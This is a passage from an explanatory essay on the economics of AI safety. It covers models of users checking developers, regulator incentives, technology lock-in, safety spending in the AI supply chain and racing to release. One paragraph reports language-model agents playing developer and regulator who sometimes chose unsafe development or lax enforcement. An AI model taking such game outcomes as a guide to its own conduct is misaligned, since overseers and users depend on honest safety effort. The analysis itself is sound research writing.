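Cheap checking probably slows the decline in safety without preventing it. The penalty was lower than the cost of safety, so developers were safe only because users checked. But when developers are safe, users who skip the checks earn slightly more than those who check, and the paper's mathematics implies that the safe state is unstable unless checking is free.

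In another set of simulations, 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error instead of copying one another. They chose at random 1% of the time and otherwise picked the option with the best payoff so far. Developers stayed mostly safe when a check cost 1, but became unsafe when it cost 2, half of what a safe system was worth to the user. With 10% random choices, however, 56% of developers were safe at that higher cost.

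Bashir and colleagues attribute this to several user strategies surviving together. Random choices kept a few users checking even when it didn't benefit them. In a real market, hospitals and banks that have to audit their suppliers might keep checking in the same way, and so might journalists and academic researchers who test AI systems for their own reasons.

### Three long-run outcomes, and a larger penalty

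The model has three simple outcomes that can last:

1. Users stay away and developers are unsafe. This is stable if an unsafe system does its user net harm.
2. Users adopt without checking and developers are unsafe. This is stable if an unsafe system is still of some net benefit to its user and the penalty is lower than the cost of safety.
3. Users adopt without checking and developers are safe. This is stable if the penalty is higher than the cost of safety.

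In the worked example, an unsafe system harms its user and the penalty of 0.5 is lower than the safety cost of 1. Of the three outcomes, only the one in which nobody uses AI is stable. Trust and safety can reinforce each other for a time, but nothing sustains them once users relax.

Raising the penalty to 1.5 fixes this. An unsafe developer then earns 2.5 from a user who never checks, while a safe one earns 3, so users can stop checking without giving developers a reason to cut corners.

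But a larger penalty does not create trust where there is none. If nobody adopts, a safe developer loses 1 and an unsafe one loses nothing, so non-adoption also remains a stable outcome. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer does better by being safe only when more than two-thirds of users adopt, assuming that none of them check. If all adopters check, the threshold falls to about 27%. Checking therefore matters most early on, when it can help a market reach the safe outcome. The penalty then keeps the market there. Bashir and colleagues similarly conclude that trust-based strategies don't change which long-run outcomes are possible but strongly influence which one the market reaches.

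In this model the penalty applies to every unsafe system that anyone adopts. If the authorities catch only one unsafe developer in ten, the fine has to be about 15 to have the same average effect as a penalty of 1.5 that always applies. Bashir and colleagues recommend combining credible sanctions with measures that make checking easier, such as standard documentation and independent evaluations. A certificate could also do this, since reading one takes much less work than testing a system.

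Lowering the cost of safety is another way to meet the condition for lasting safety. If developers learned from wide deployment how to provide the same safety for 0.4 instead of 1, the original penalty of 0.5 would be enough. If the safety feature improved the product so much that its alignment tax was negative, no penalty would be necessary. In the hopeful account of AI, costs fall in this way, but *Trust or Check?* keeps the cost of safety fixed. The model leaves out the step in which revenue and experience make the next system safer, and so may underestimate how far trust and safety can support each other.

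### Trusting a regulator instead

Users might save themselves the work of checking developers by relying on a regulator. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that shares several authors with *Trust or Check?*, models this arrangement. In the model, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI and decide whether to spend some of it on enforcing the rules.

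In the basic version, a lax regulator receives the same funding as a strict one and saves the cost of enforcement. Regulators therefore always do better by being lax, and even severe penalties for unsafe developers achieve nothing because regulators have no reason to impose them.

The first of two remedies tested was to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. This could produce another cycle, in which regulators enforced the rules until developers became safe, then stopped because they had nobody left to catch, and unsafe developers came back. The market could also settle at no adoption when unsafe AI did users net harm and few of them trusted it at the start.

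The other remedy was to let users see each regulator's reputation and refuse AI systems overseen by a lax one. A regulator in the model receives 4 when users adopt. If enforcement costs 0.5, the regulator gains by enforcing the rules to keep its funding, and the simulations reached widespread trust, strict regulation and safe development. If enforcement costs 5, a strict regulator spends more than it receives, so this remedy fails. It can even make users worse off when an unsafe system would still have been useful to them, because they give up that benefit without getting a safe system.

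Enforcement could well be costly for advanced AI. Alalawi and colleagues point out that evaluators need expensive computing equipment and have to compete with developers for the same experts. They suggest that governments build their own capacity to assess AI systems or subsidize organizations that do it well.

In their model, users can see a regulator's reputation without spending time or money, which avoids the problem at the center of *Trust or Check?*. If following a regulator's record took time and money, users would have the same reason to stop watching a good regulator as they have to stop checking a safe developer. Watching one regulator probably takes less of both than testing many AI systems, so the problem might be smaller, but it would not disappear.

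Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the game. They told three AI agents the payoffs and asked them to act as user, developer and regulator. All three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in some experiments and on Mistral Large in others.

In single-round games, letting users condition their trust on the regulator's reputation had opposite effects on the two models' agents. GPT-4o's agents became more trusting and more compliant, even when enforcement was expensive. Mistral's agents had mostly chosen trust, safety and strict regulation without this option, but with it, users refused to trust, developers behaved unsafely and regulators were lax. In ten-round games, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral's agents dipped and then recovered.

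These results are weak evidence of how people would behave. The agents may have been repeating attitudes towards regulation from their training data, as Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge, and newer language models have since replaced both of those tested. Each game also had only three players, with no population in which successful behavior could spread, so the experiment doesn't test the selection process in the earlier evolutionary models. The experiment is a good reason not to use a language model to forecast the effects of a policy.

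### Harm that users cannot detect or do not bear

In *Trust or Check?*, a check always reveals whether a developer is safe. If a check on an unsafe system instead found the problem only 10% of the time, a user who checks every round would stay for about 6.5 of the 10 rounds on average. With the original penalty of 0.5, the unsafe developer would earn about 2.3 a round from this user instead of 0.35, and the share of adopters who have to check would rise from 16% to 41%. If checks found the problem less than about 3.5% of the time, being unsafe would be more profitable even when every adopter checks every round.

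Cheaper checks would not solve this problem, because they would still miss most of the harm. A larger penalty might not either, since a regulator can punish only the harm it finds. Reputation is therefore weakest for the rare and concealed failures that buyers have the most trouble judging.

Leaving after the first harmful round also works only if the first harm is bearable. In the worked example, that harm is a loss of 0.8, or 0.08 a round averaged over ten rounds. If the loss were 100, a careful user would lose an average of 10 a round and leave too late to avoid it.

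Harm to strangers is a different problem, because users may see it and still have no reason to act. If all the harm from an unsafe system falls on other people, a user who never checks earns 4 whether the system is safe or not. A user who plays tit for tat against an unsafe developer earns only 0.2, because he pays for the checks and gives up a system that works well for him. Users who care only about their own payoff therefore won't check, and developers will be unsafe unless the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. Some customers do care about strangers or fear bad publicity, but the developer's incentive then depends on how many such customers there are.

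The developers in *Trust or Check?* also never change their behavior partway through a relationship. A real developer might be safe until its customers relaxed and then cut corners. In the worked example, a developer that did this after three rounds would earn about 2.1 a round from users who still check a quarter of the time, compared with 3 for staying safe. If those users checked only 5% of the time, it would earn very slightly more than by staying safe. Cutting corners in only the last two rounds would earn more even if users checked a quarter of the time, for the same reason that Klein and Leffler's seller cheats when it knows it is about to close. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* included players who build trust in order to exploit it, and trust still spread, which suggests that occasional checks can deter much of this behavior.

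Users may also learn more slowly than the models assume, as the delegation experiment by Erlei and colleagues suggests. Slow learning would give an unsafe developer more time to profit before its customers left, but it might also delay the point at which users stop checking safe developers.

Finally, Bashir and colleagues leave out competition between developers. In their model, a user who leaves an unsafe developer goes without AI, but a real customer can often switch to a rival. If a safe rival is available, tit for tat in the worked example beats blind adoption once about 5% of developers are unsafe, rather than 28%, because a user who finds a problem no longer has to give up the benefits of AI. Competition could therefore make customers more vigilant if they can switch easily. Under lock-in, where a design keeps its lead because others already use it, a customer may discover that a system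 is unsafe and stay anyway.

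## Does early adoption favour the safer design or the first one?

Staying with an unsafe system can be a sensible choice. A widely used design often becomes cheaper and more reliable, and other products start to work with it, so a better design with few users can be the worse purchase. Each adoption of a design therefore makes the next more likely, a process called positive feedback. The economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that chance events can lead a market to settle on a technology that isn't necessarily the best, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies then do little to change the result.

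### How an early lead decides a market

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) contains an earlier version of the model. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and permanently choose one of two designs. Half of them naturally prefer one design and half prefer the other. Each adoption of a design raises its value to later buyers. Nobody owns either design, so nobody can cut its price to win customers. Buyers consider only what each design is worth to them when they choose.

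Suppose cautious buyers value a safer design at 10 and its rival at 8, other buyers value them the other way round, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a design's value. If the rival has 50 adopters and the safer design has 25, a cautious buyer chooses the rival, because it is worth 13 (8 + 5) and the safer design is worth 12.5 (10 + 2.5). Cautious buyers choose the rival whenever it leads by more than 20 adopters, because (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20. Likewise, the other buyers choose the safer design whenever it leads by more than 20. Once either design leads by 21, every later buyer chooses it and its lead keeps growing.

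Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each buyer, like the winnings of a gambler who bets a dollar on every coin toss. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* takes its formula for the winner from the gambler's ruin problem. From an even start, one design pulls 21 ahead after an average of 441 buyers, and each design wins half the time. Somebody who knew every buyer's preferences still couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order in which the buyers would arrive.

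Chance can decide which design wins only because adoption makes a design more attractive. If adoption had no effect on a design's appeal, each type of buyer would keep choosing its favorite and the market would split evenly. The designs also share the market if they become more expensive as more people adopt them, as hydroelectric power does once builders have used the best sites for dams. Even when adoption makes a design more attractive, both designs can survive if the gains from further adoption stop early enough.

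The next table shows how often the safer design wins under different starting conditions. The percentages come from applying the gambler's formula to the numbers above.

| Start of the market | 45% of buyers are cautious | 50% are cautious | 55% are cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both designs launch together | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| The rival sells to 15 buyers before the safer design appears | Under 1% | 14% | 70% |
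| A government buys 10 copies of the safer design first | 11% | 74% | Over 99% |

A head start matters a lot when buyers are evenly divided, which is one reason developers want to release early. But a modest majority of cautious buyers is usually enough to overcome a head start. Luck matters more when feedback is stronger. If each adopter added 0.5 instead of 0.1, a lead of five would settle the market, and the safer design would win only 73% of the time from an even start, even if 55% of buyers were cautious.

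None of these percentages takes account of harm to strangers, and neither does the process that produces them.

### The price of waiting

A subsidy can help the safer design as much as an early purchase order. In an evenly divided market, paying 1 to every buyer of the safer design from the beginning raises its chance of winning from 50% to 74%, the same increase as from the order for ten copies.

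The same help has almost no effect later. Once the rival leads by 221 copies, a cautious buyer would need a subsidy of more than 20 to choose the safer design, or a government would have to buy about 200 copies to close the gap. Arthur therefore recommends that a government with a clear favorite "tilt" the market toward it at the outset. He also warns that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance has little room for error, since a small subsidy won't revive the weaker one and a large subsidy may drive out the leader.

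This advice is awkward for anyone who wants to promote safer AI, because a government knows least about which design is safer when its money has the most effect. Rare failures may take years to appear. Arthur notes that a technology's eventual value can be hard to establish, and that exploring many unproven technologies is costly.

### The submarine reactor

In nuclear power, an early customer probably did tip the market towards one type of reactor, a choice that affects safety. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from the core, while other types use a gas or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. According to the trade publication NEI Magazine, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and light water was not an obvious choice for wide commercial use.

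Light water reactors nevertheless came to dominate. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes this largely to their early adoption and heavy development, led by the US Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines. When electricity companies later began ordering power stations, engineers had more experience with light water than with other designs. That experience made light water more attractive to buy, and each purchase added to it.

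The Navy's orders resembled the government order in the table, except that the Navy was choosing a submarine engine and had no particular reason to ask which reactor would be safest near a city. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* describes the light-water reactor as not inherently safe, meaning that it relies on equipment and operators to prevent accidents that the physics of another design might rule out. The paper argues that reliance on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents.

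Cowan gives stronger evidence for why light water won than for what the world lost by adopting it. He reports that light water "is considered inferior", but its competitors never received the same investment or ran for as many years. Comparing them with a mature design therefore means guessing what they might have become, and wider use might have revealed faults in them too.

The lock-in was to a type of design, the light-water reactor. More than one manufacturer sold these reactors, so manufacturers could still compete, but switching suppliers wouldn't have helped an electricity company much.

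### The case against lock-in

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices have lasting effects, but doubt that markets often keep a product that people know to be worse. A choice that looks poor in hindsight may have been reasonable given what people knew at the time. If everyone would gain more from switching than the switch costs, somebody can usually make money by arranging it.

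Liebowitz and Margolis develop this point with another of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B improves faster with use. Arthur expects everyone to choose A, even though B would serve a large market better. Liebowitz and Margolis recast the technologies as two sites where firms can settle and benefit from having others nearby. The owner of site B can offer cheap leases to the first arrivals and recover the money from higher rents later. If each owner expects to attract 100 firms, B's owner can profitably spend up to 2,090 on such offers and A's owner only 1,450, so B should win despite its poor start.

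AI fits this account better than Arthur's, since developers own their models and set the prices. A developer with a safer model could sell it at a loss until enough customers had joined, but could then recover only what later customers were willing to pay. In the invented example where most of the damage falls on strangers, customers would pay only half of what the safety feature costs, which leaves nothing to cover the early discounts. So ownership can help a safer design succeed only if the design is better for its buyers, not just for other people.

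Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the video recorder. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The competing VHS format used a larger cassette, which could hold more tape. RCA began selling a VHS machine in the summer of 1977, advertising four hours of recording for $1,000, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Sony matched its competitors' prices and other improvements but could never match the longest playing time.

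VHS overcame a rival's early lead with a product that buyers preferred. Buyers could check the length of a tape themselves, but they would have had more trouble checking whether one recorder was slightly less likely to catch fire. The VHS story is encouraging for the kinds of AI safety that customers notice, such as accurate instruction-following. It is much less relevant to rare or concealed failures, because a later product can't win customers with an advantage they don't see.

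Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) conclude that claims of lock-in to inferior products lack empirical support in private markets, and that less is known about other settings. Nuclear power developed largely outside private markets, because a navy and several governments shaped it. The two positions may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Lock-in to an inferior design is more plausible for a technology with public backing and dangers that are hard to judge than for a consumer product, where proven cases are rare.

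### What could produce a lasting lead in AI

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a common worry that companies with many customers gather more data and can afford more computing power, use both to train better models, and so attract still more customers. The same data could also make a model safer, because a system that handles a million conversations a day will produce more failures to study than one that handles a thousand. But user data mostly contains what users noticed or complained about, so it may include very little about harm to people who don't use the system.

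**Integration into work.** To switch developers, a firm has to repeat some of the work it did to write instructions for its current model, connect the model to its records and train its staff. If switching costs $300,000 and a safer model would save the firm $100,000 a year, the switch takes three years to pay for itself. Frequent releases probably make switching easier. A firm has to test each new model from its current developer anyway, so testing a competitor's at the same time adds less work than it would if models stayed the same for years.

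Programmers write software around the models that people already use, which makes those models more useful. The reference entry *Path Dependence* gives the older example of railway gauges, where a track width is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it. In AI, the effect depends on whether the software works with only one developer's models. A tool that lets users choose among several developers' models makes it easier to switch.

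**Models that help build models.** A developer can use its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one. This feedback doesn't need customers, so it could favour whichever developer has the most capable internal model. Small differences would also compound. If one developer improves its models by 10% per generation and a more careful one by 8%, the first is 20% ahead after ten generations. But the same assistance could speed up safety research, and a model whose work needs less checking would be more useful for research of any kind. The feedback could therefore favour either developer, depending on whether safety slows the work or makes it more dependable.

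Safety work can also become cheaper with practice, as it did at OpenAI after GPT-3. That would favour a developer that started working on safety early, though not necessarily the one that released first.

### Customers who buy from several developers

Payment records suggest that early customers are not strongly locked in to their AI provider. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* covers businesses that use Ramp's payment services. In January 2026, the monthly cancellation rate among these businesses was about 4% for OpenAI and almost the same for Anthropic. If that rate stayed constant, about 39% of customers would leave within a year (1 − 0.96¹²).

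About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. The share of all businesses in the data that paid both doubled in a year, from 8% to 16%. Ramp infers that most of Anthropic's growth came from OpenAI customers who added Anthropic as a second developer, since OpenAI would have had more cancellations if many had switched.

This overlap is hard to reconcile with Arthur's assumption that each buyer picks one design and keeps it. A firm can try a safer model that arrives late with one team or on one task, and expand its use if it does well, without abandoning its first choice. Ramp also says businesses may be trying out a second developer before settling on one, in which case the overlap should shrink.

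However, adding a developer isn't the same as switching. A firm's engineers might use one model and its sales staff another, each firmly attached to their own. The records show only whether a business pays a developer, not how much work it gives that developer or how hard any particular job would be to move. They also cover only one payment company's customers, and newer models have appeared since January.

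When customers can easily switch developers, they can leave a careless one, but they can also leave a careful one as soon as a competitor offers more capability. And if every developer builds the same type of system, switching does not remove a weakness that all of them share, just as changing suppliers did not remove the weaknesses common to light-water reactors.

### How scrutiny of the leader can help a careless newcomer

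A lead in users and data can also bring a disadvantage. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that the same safety failure harms a large company's reputation more than a small company's, because more people use the large company's model and find its faults. Some rules also apply only to developers that use a great deal of computing power. The researchers therefore use a mathematical model in which the established company has to meet a stricter safety limit than the newcomer.

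Each company has a set of questions and decides how many to pair with the most useful answer and how many with the safest one. It then fits a linear regression, a simple statistical model, to those pairs. Jagadeesan and colleagues chose linear regression because its errors shrink with more data much as language models' errors do. They ask how much data the newcomer needs to outperform the established company while staying within its own safety limit.

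Using the safest answer for a share s of its questions leaves an established company with a performance error of s²D even with unlimited data, where D measures how much the safest and most useful answers differ. A newcomer with no safety limit can train entirely on useful answers, so its error comes only from having too little data. That error falls roughly in proportion to N^(−0.34), where N is the number of its data points and the exponent is an estimate from real language models.

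The newcomer can therefore win with a finite amount of data even against a company with an infinite amount. If closer scrutiny makes the established company raise its share of safe answers from 10% to 20%, its error quadruples. The newcomer can then match it with about 1/59 of the data it needed before, since 4^(1/0.34) is about 59.

The result is less extreme when the established company's data is also limited. While that company is small, its safety limit hardly matters, and a newcomer needs about as much data as the established company has. In a middle range, a tenfold increase in the established company's data multiplies the amount the newcomer needs by only about 5.6. Beyond that range, the amount the newcomer needs stops growing.

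Jagadeesan and colleagues present this mainly as good news for competition, because it makes a concentrated market easier to enter. It's more troubling for safety, because the newcomer wins customers by leaving out precautions that the leader has to take, and those customers respond only to performance. The model doesn't cover what happens after the newcomer enters. As the newcomer gains users, it should attract more scrutiny and have to become more careful, but another careless company could then enter the same way.

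How much this matters depends on how much safety and usefulness conflict. In the formula, when D is small, the established company has little error for the newcomer to exploit, so the newcomer needs far more data. The more favourable results on the alignment tax, where careful training barely changed a model's general test scores, suggest the newcomer's advantage may be small for most tasks. It would be larger where safety means refusing something customers want.

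Jagadeesan and colleagues find that a newcomer with its own safety limit can still enter if that limit is looser than the leader's, but the data it needs increases without bound as the two limits approach each other. A regulator that exempts small developers therefore makes entry easier partly by letting them be less safe. Applying the same limit to everyone would end that advantage, but it would also protect the companies that already have the most data.

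## Who in the AI supply chain profits from paying for safety?

A travel agency with a customer service chatbot usually buys the underlying model from a developer, and either company can pay to make the chatbot safer. The developer can train the model on more examples of good behavior before selling it, and the agency can then train it further on its customers' questions. Whether either does so depends on who loses money when the chatbot goes wrong.

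The firm that deploys an AI system often profits from paying for safety, because it can be liable for the harm the system causes. Clifford Chance's guide *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that many contracts leave the customer with the risk of what an AI agent does. Mondaq's *AI vendor liability squeeze* cites a study in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, though it also describes a lawsuit that treats the software vendor Workday as an agent of the employers who used its hiring system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that making users responsible can worsen risk management when they have little practical control over the software.

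Tsoy models this arrangement. Firms that deploy an AI system face fines or damage to their reputation when it causes accidents, while the developer faces neither directly. The developer still has a reason to care about safety, because firms will pay more for a system that causes fewer accidents.

### How the model works

One developer sells access to several competing firms, in four steps:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
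2. Each firm bargains separately with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and customer demand then determines their prices.

Before fees, a firm's cost per unit sold is a + b/n^β, where n is the amount of safety data behind its product. The first term, a, is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, including the cost of accidents that training can't prevent. The second term is the cost of avoidable accidents, and β measures how quickly data reduces it. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves this cost, because 4^0.5 = 2.

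For example, if a is 0.48 and b is 0.04, the cost is 0.48 + 0.04/2 = 0.50 with 4 units of data, 0.49 with 16 units, and 0.485 with 64. Each fourfold increase in data reduces the cost by half as much as the previous one.

The model assumes that extra safety data never makes a product less useful. This assumption is reasonable for careful training, but not for the crude refusal training that damaged AI models' reasoning.

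### Why rivals spend more on safety than suits them

Suppose two firms sell products with a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Prices and costs are scaled so that a customer would pay at most 1 for the first unit of either product. If a firm's unit cost is c and its rival's is r, Tsoy's formula gives the firm's sales per customer as (1.2 − 2c + 0.8r)/3.36, and its profit per customer is the square of that number.

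With unit costs of 0.5, each firm sells 0.179 units per customer and earns 0.0319. If one firm cuts its cost to 0.49 by preventing accidents, its profit rises to 0.0340. Its rival's profit falls to 0.0310, because the safer firm sells more and pushes prices down. The safer firm gains about 0.0022, but the two firms' combined profit rises by only 0.0013.

Now suppose that the data needed for this improvement costs 0.0016 per customer. Each firm gains at least 0.0021 by buying it, whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then earns 0.0332 before paying for the data and 0.0316 afterwards, less than the 0.0319 it started with. Both firms would have earned more by agreeing not to improve safety, but competition prevents that.

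This extra spending isn't necessarily wasteful, because customers gain from lower prices. Counting their gain, the first firm's improvement is worth about 0.0025 in total, more than the firm itself receives. With β at 0.5, the two firms use about 41% more safety data than would maximize their joint profit, but about 8% less than would be best for firms and customers together. Three or more firms this similar would exceed that second benchmark too. (It leaves out any direct harm to customers that firms don't pay for.)

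However, a market with less competition can produce safer products, because its firms earn more on each sale. This differs from Tsoy's comparison, which is between competing firms and the same firms acting together. If the two firms' products were unrelated, each firm would use about 11% more safety data than it does as a rival. With ten similar firms instead of two, a firm that cut its unit cost by 0.01 would gain only about 0.0009 per customer, and each firm would want about half as much safety data.

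Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, find a related effect on product quality in general. In their model, one developer serves two competing firms, which pay to adapt its model to their own field. Policies that push down the firms' prices also reduce what a better product earns, so the firms may invest less in quality. Such policies help customers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Policies that make the firms compete harder on quality always help customers but reduce the firms' profits. A rule requiring firms to publish their accident rates might work this way.

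Tsoy also assumes that a firm's own safety data helps only that firm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes the opposite about checking AI systems. One firm's checking produces tools, legal precedents and knowledge that every other firm can use, so firms check too little, like the users in *Trust or Check?*. Firms that bear none of the damage from failures don't check at all. Tsoy's assumption probably fits private training data, while the opposite assumption fits a published test or a warning about a new kind of attack. Firms might therefore spend a lot on the safety of their own products and very little on shared knowledge.

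### Why the developer may spend too little

The developer's general safety data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. Tsoy represents this by counting n of the developer's examples as n^ρ of the firm's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 general examples do as much for the agency as 100 of its own. But the same 10,000 examples help every customer, so with 200 customers they replace 20,000 examples that the firms would otherwise have to collect.

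Each firm aims for a certain total amount of safety and adds whatever the developer hasn't supplied. If the target is 100 units and the developer supplies the equivalent of 60, each firm adds 40. If the developer raises its contribution to 80, each firm adds only 20 and the products are no safer, but the developer can charge more because it has saved its customers money. Products become safer only if the developer supplies more than 100 units, which it may do if it has enough customers.

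The developer pays for all of its safety data but receives only part of the value it creates. Suppose the hypothetical safety feature worth $2 million a year to each of ten customers costs $12 million instead of $4 million. If bargaining splits the benefit equally, the developer would collect $10 million and lose $2 million, so it won't build a feature worth $20 million. The customers could cover the shortfall and still benefit. But each one bargains alone, after the developer has decided how much to spend, so none has a reason to offer more.

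A developer that charges a flat subscription collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's total profit, assuming that ρ is 0.5, bargaining splits the benefit equally and firms still add data of their own. If it charges by use, as many developers do, it collects about 18% in the two-firm example. A usage fee raises the cost of every sale, so a firm that pays it also loses business to its rival. Each dollar of usage fees therefore costs the firm about $1.19, which leaves less for the developer to bargain over.

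The developer can spend too much. When it supplies all the safety data, it also profits from the rivalry between its customers, since each will pay for an advantage over the other. In the two-firm example, a developer that charges a subscription and keeps more than 60% of the benefit spends more than the amount that would maximize the industry's total profit.

Tsoy also considers a market with several developers. If switching between them is costly, competition lowers their fees without changing how much they spend on safety. A firm with an alternative supplier can demand a lower fee, but it still pays the same premium for a safer model. This result does not account for a race to release first. If firms turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, no developer earns fees by supplying the shared safety data, and products are generally less safe.

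### Subsidies, standards and liability

The best way to raise safety depends on who is already paying for it. In Tsoy's model, the main options have these effects:

| Measure | If firms add their own safety data | If the developer supplies all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for firms' data | Products become safer | No change, unless it is large enough for firms to start adding data |
| Subsidy for the developer's data | Firms add less, and products are no safer unless the developer passes the firms' target | Products become safer |
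| Minimum for the developer's model | Firms add less, and products are no safer unless the minimum passes the firms' target | Products become safer if the minimum is above the current level |
| Minimum for the finished product | Products become safer if the minimum is above the firms' target | Products become safer if the minimum is above the current level |
| Larger fines for accidents | Products become safer | Products become safer |

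If β is 0.5, a subsidy that halves the cost of firms' safety data leads them to use about 59% more of it, which lowers the cost of avoidable accidents by about 21%. Subsidizing the developer can be worthwhile even when it doesn't make products safer, because the developer does once what many firms would otherwise each do separately. The government could recover some of the cost by taxing the firms that benefit.

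Fines and strict minimums cost the government less but reduce profits. If they are too severe, firms may decide not to use AI, or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which is optimistic for a product whose failures are hard to see.

An extension of the model makes the developer liable for accidents. If the law only moves some of the firms' existing liability to the developer, safety doesn't change. The developer raises its fees to cover what it expects to pay, which leaves each firm no better or worse off.

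That result requires the developer and each firm to bargain over the firm's own safety spending as well as the fee. Many firms have much less influence. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, writes that AI vendors often set liability terms in their own interest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the more traditional view that a company that isn't exposed to losses will invest too little in preventing them. It also notes that a contract between the developer and the deploying firm doesn't cover the person harmed. Where companies can't bargain over every risk, it probably does matter which of them the law holds responsible.

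New liability gives companies more reason to invest in safety when the added costs come from accidents that training can prevent. Costs from accidents that would happen anyway only make the business less profitable, which reduces the return on safety spending.

In Tsoy's formula, the incentive is proportional to the avoidable cost of accidents times the gap between the most a customer would pay for a unit and the unit's unavoidable cost. If new liability raises the avoidable cost by 50% and doesn't change the gap, the incentive rises by 50%. If it raises the avoidable cost by 25% but shrinks the gap by 40%, the incentive falls by 25%, since 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75.

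### How a weak standard can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak standard can make products less safe if it applies only to the deploying firm. None of the minimum standards in Tsoy's model has this effect.

In one economic model, a developer and one deploying firm first agree on how to share the revenue. The developer then builds an AI model with some level of safety, and the firm raises it further. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

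Suppose they split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each earns 0.5/2 − 0.25² = 0.1875. A regulator then requires the firm's finished product to reach at least 0.49, which looks harmless because the product is already safer than that.

But the developer can now add nothing and leave all the work to the firm. The firm meets the standard because it still makes a tiny profit of 0.0049 by doing so. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by as much as a quarter.

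In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies can renegotiate the split, and the final safety level is also 0.49. They prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak standard will lower safety. In another example, one developer supplies three firms in different fields, and a standard that applies only to the firms makes two of the three products less safe.

Setting minimums for both companies works much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without these rules, if the developer raised safety to 0.5, the firm would add only 0.25, and the developer would earn just 0.125. Regulation lets each company rely on the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

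### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues use a simple cost formula and don't directly model competition or bargaining. Two more specific assumptions seem to explain most of the difference.

The more important difference is how a firm responds when the developer cuts back on safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated firm adds the same 0.25 of safety however much the developer provides, so a developer that cuts back ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. The standard removes much of that penalty by forcing the firm to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's firms already make up the shortfall to reach their own target, so a minimum below that target has no effect.

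The timing of the deal also matters, especially when the developer supplies all the safety data. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer and the firm agree on their shares before either invests, so the developer keeps its full share while the firm pays to meet the standard. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the developer has invested, so a developer that leaves more work to its customers has to accept a lower fee.

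Tsoy's account is closer to the case of a firm that buys access to a finished model, while Laufer and colleagues' is closer to that of a partnership that agrees to share revenue before the model exists. Neither paper measures how real firms respond when a developer cuts back on safety, which would be the most useful evidence. Until such evidence exists, a moderate minimum safety standard for both the developer and the deploying firm looks safer than a weak one for deploying firms alone, because it avoids the trap that Laufer and colleagues describe and doesn't reduce safety in Tsoy's model.

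### Accidents outside the model

Tsoy covers ordinary errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophes. If β is 0.5, cutting the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes a million times as much safety data. No firm would pay for that, and more data may not reduce some rare failures at all.

Harm to strangers also gives neither company a reason to invest unless it costs the deploying firm fines or business.

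In another extension, Tsoy counts harm that customers suffer and firms don't pay for. Including this harm doesn't always raise the best level of safety spending. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, and each sale still causes whatever harm training can't remove. If that remaining harm is serious enough, selling less does more good than further training.

The main results also assume that AI lowers costs only modestly, so no firm can use it to drive its rivals out of business. If a firm could, it might gain far more from getting a capable model early than from a small saving on accidents.

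## When does rivalry push developers to release too early?

In Tsoy's model, the developer decides how much to spend on safety but not when to release. Testing a finished system for another six months is also a safety measure, and its alignment tax is mostly delay. A rival that releases first may gain a lasting share of the market (a first-mover advantage). Developers may therefore release earlier than they would if they could agree to wait.

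### A race in which everyone decides once

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster. In this model, extra teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can information about the teams' skill.

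For example, suppose each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. Solving the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
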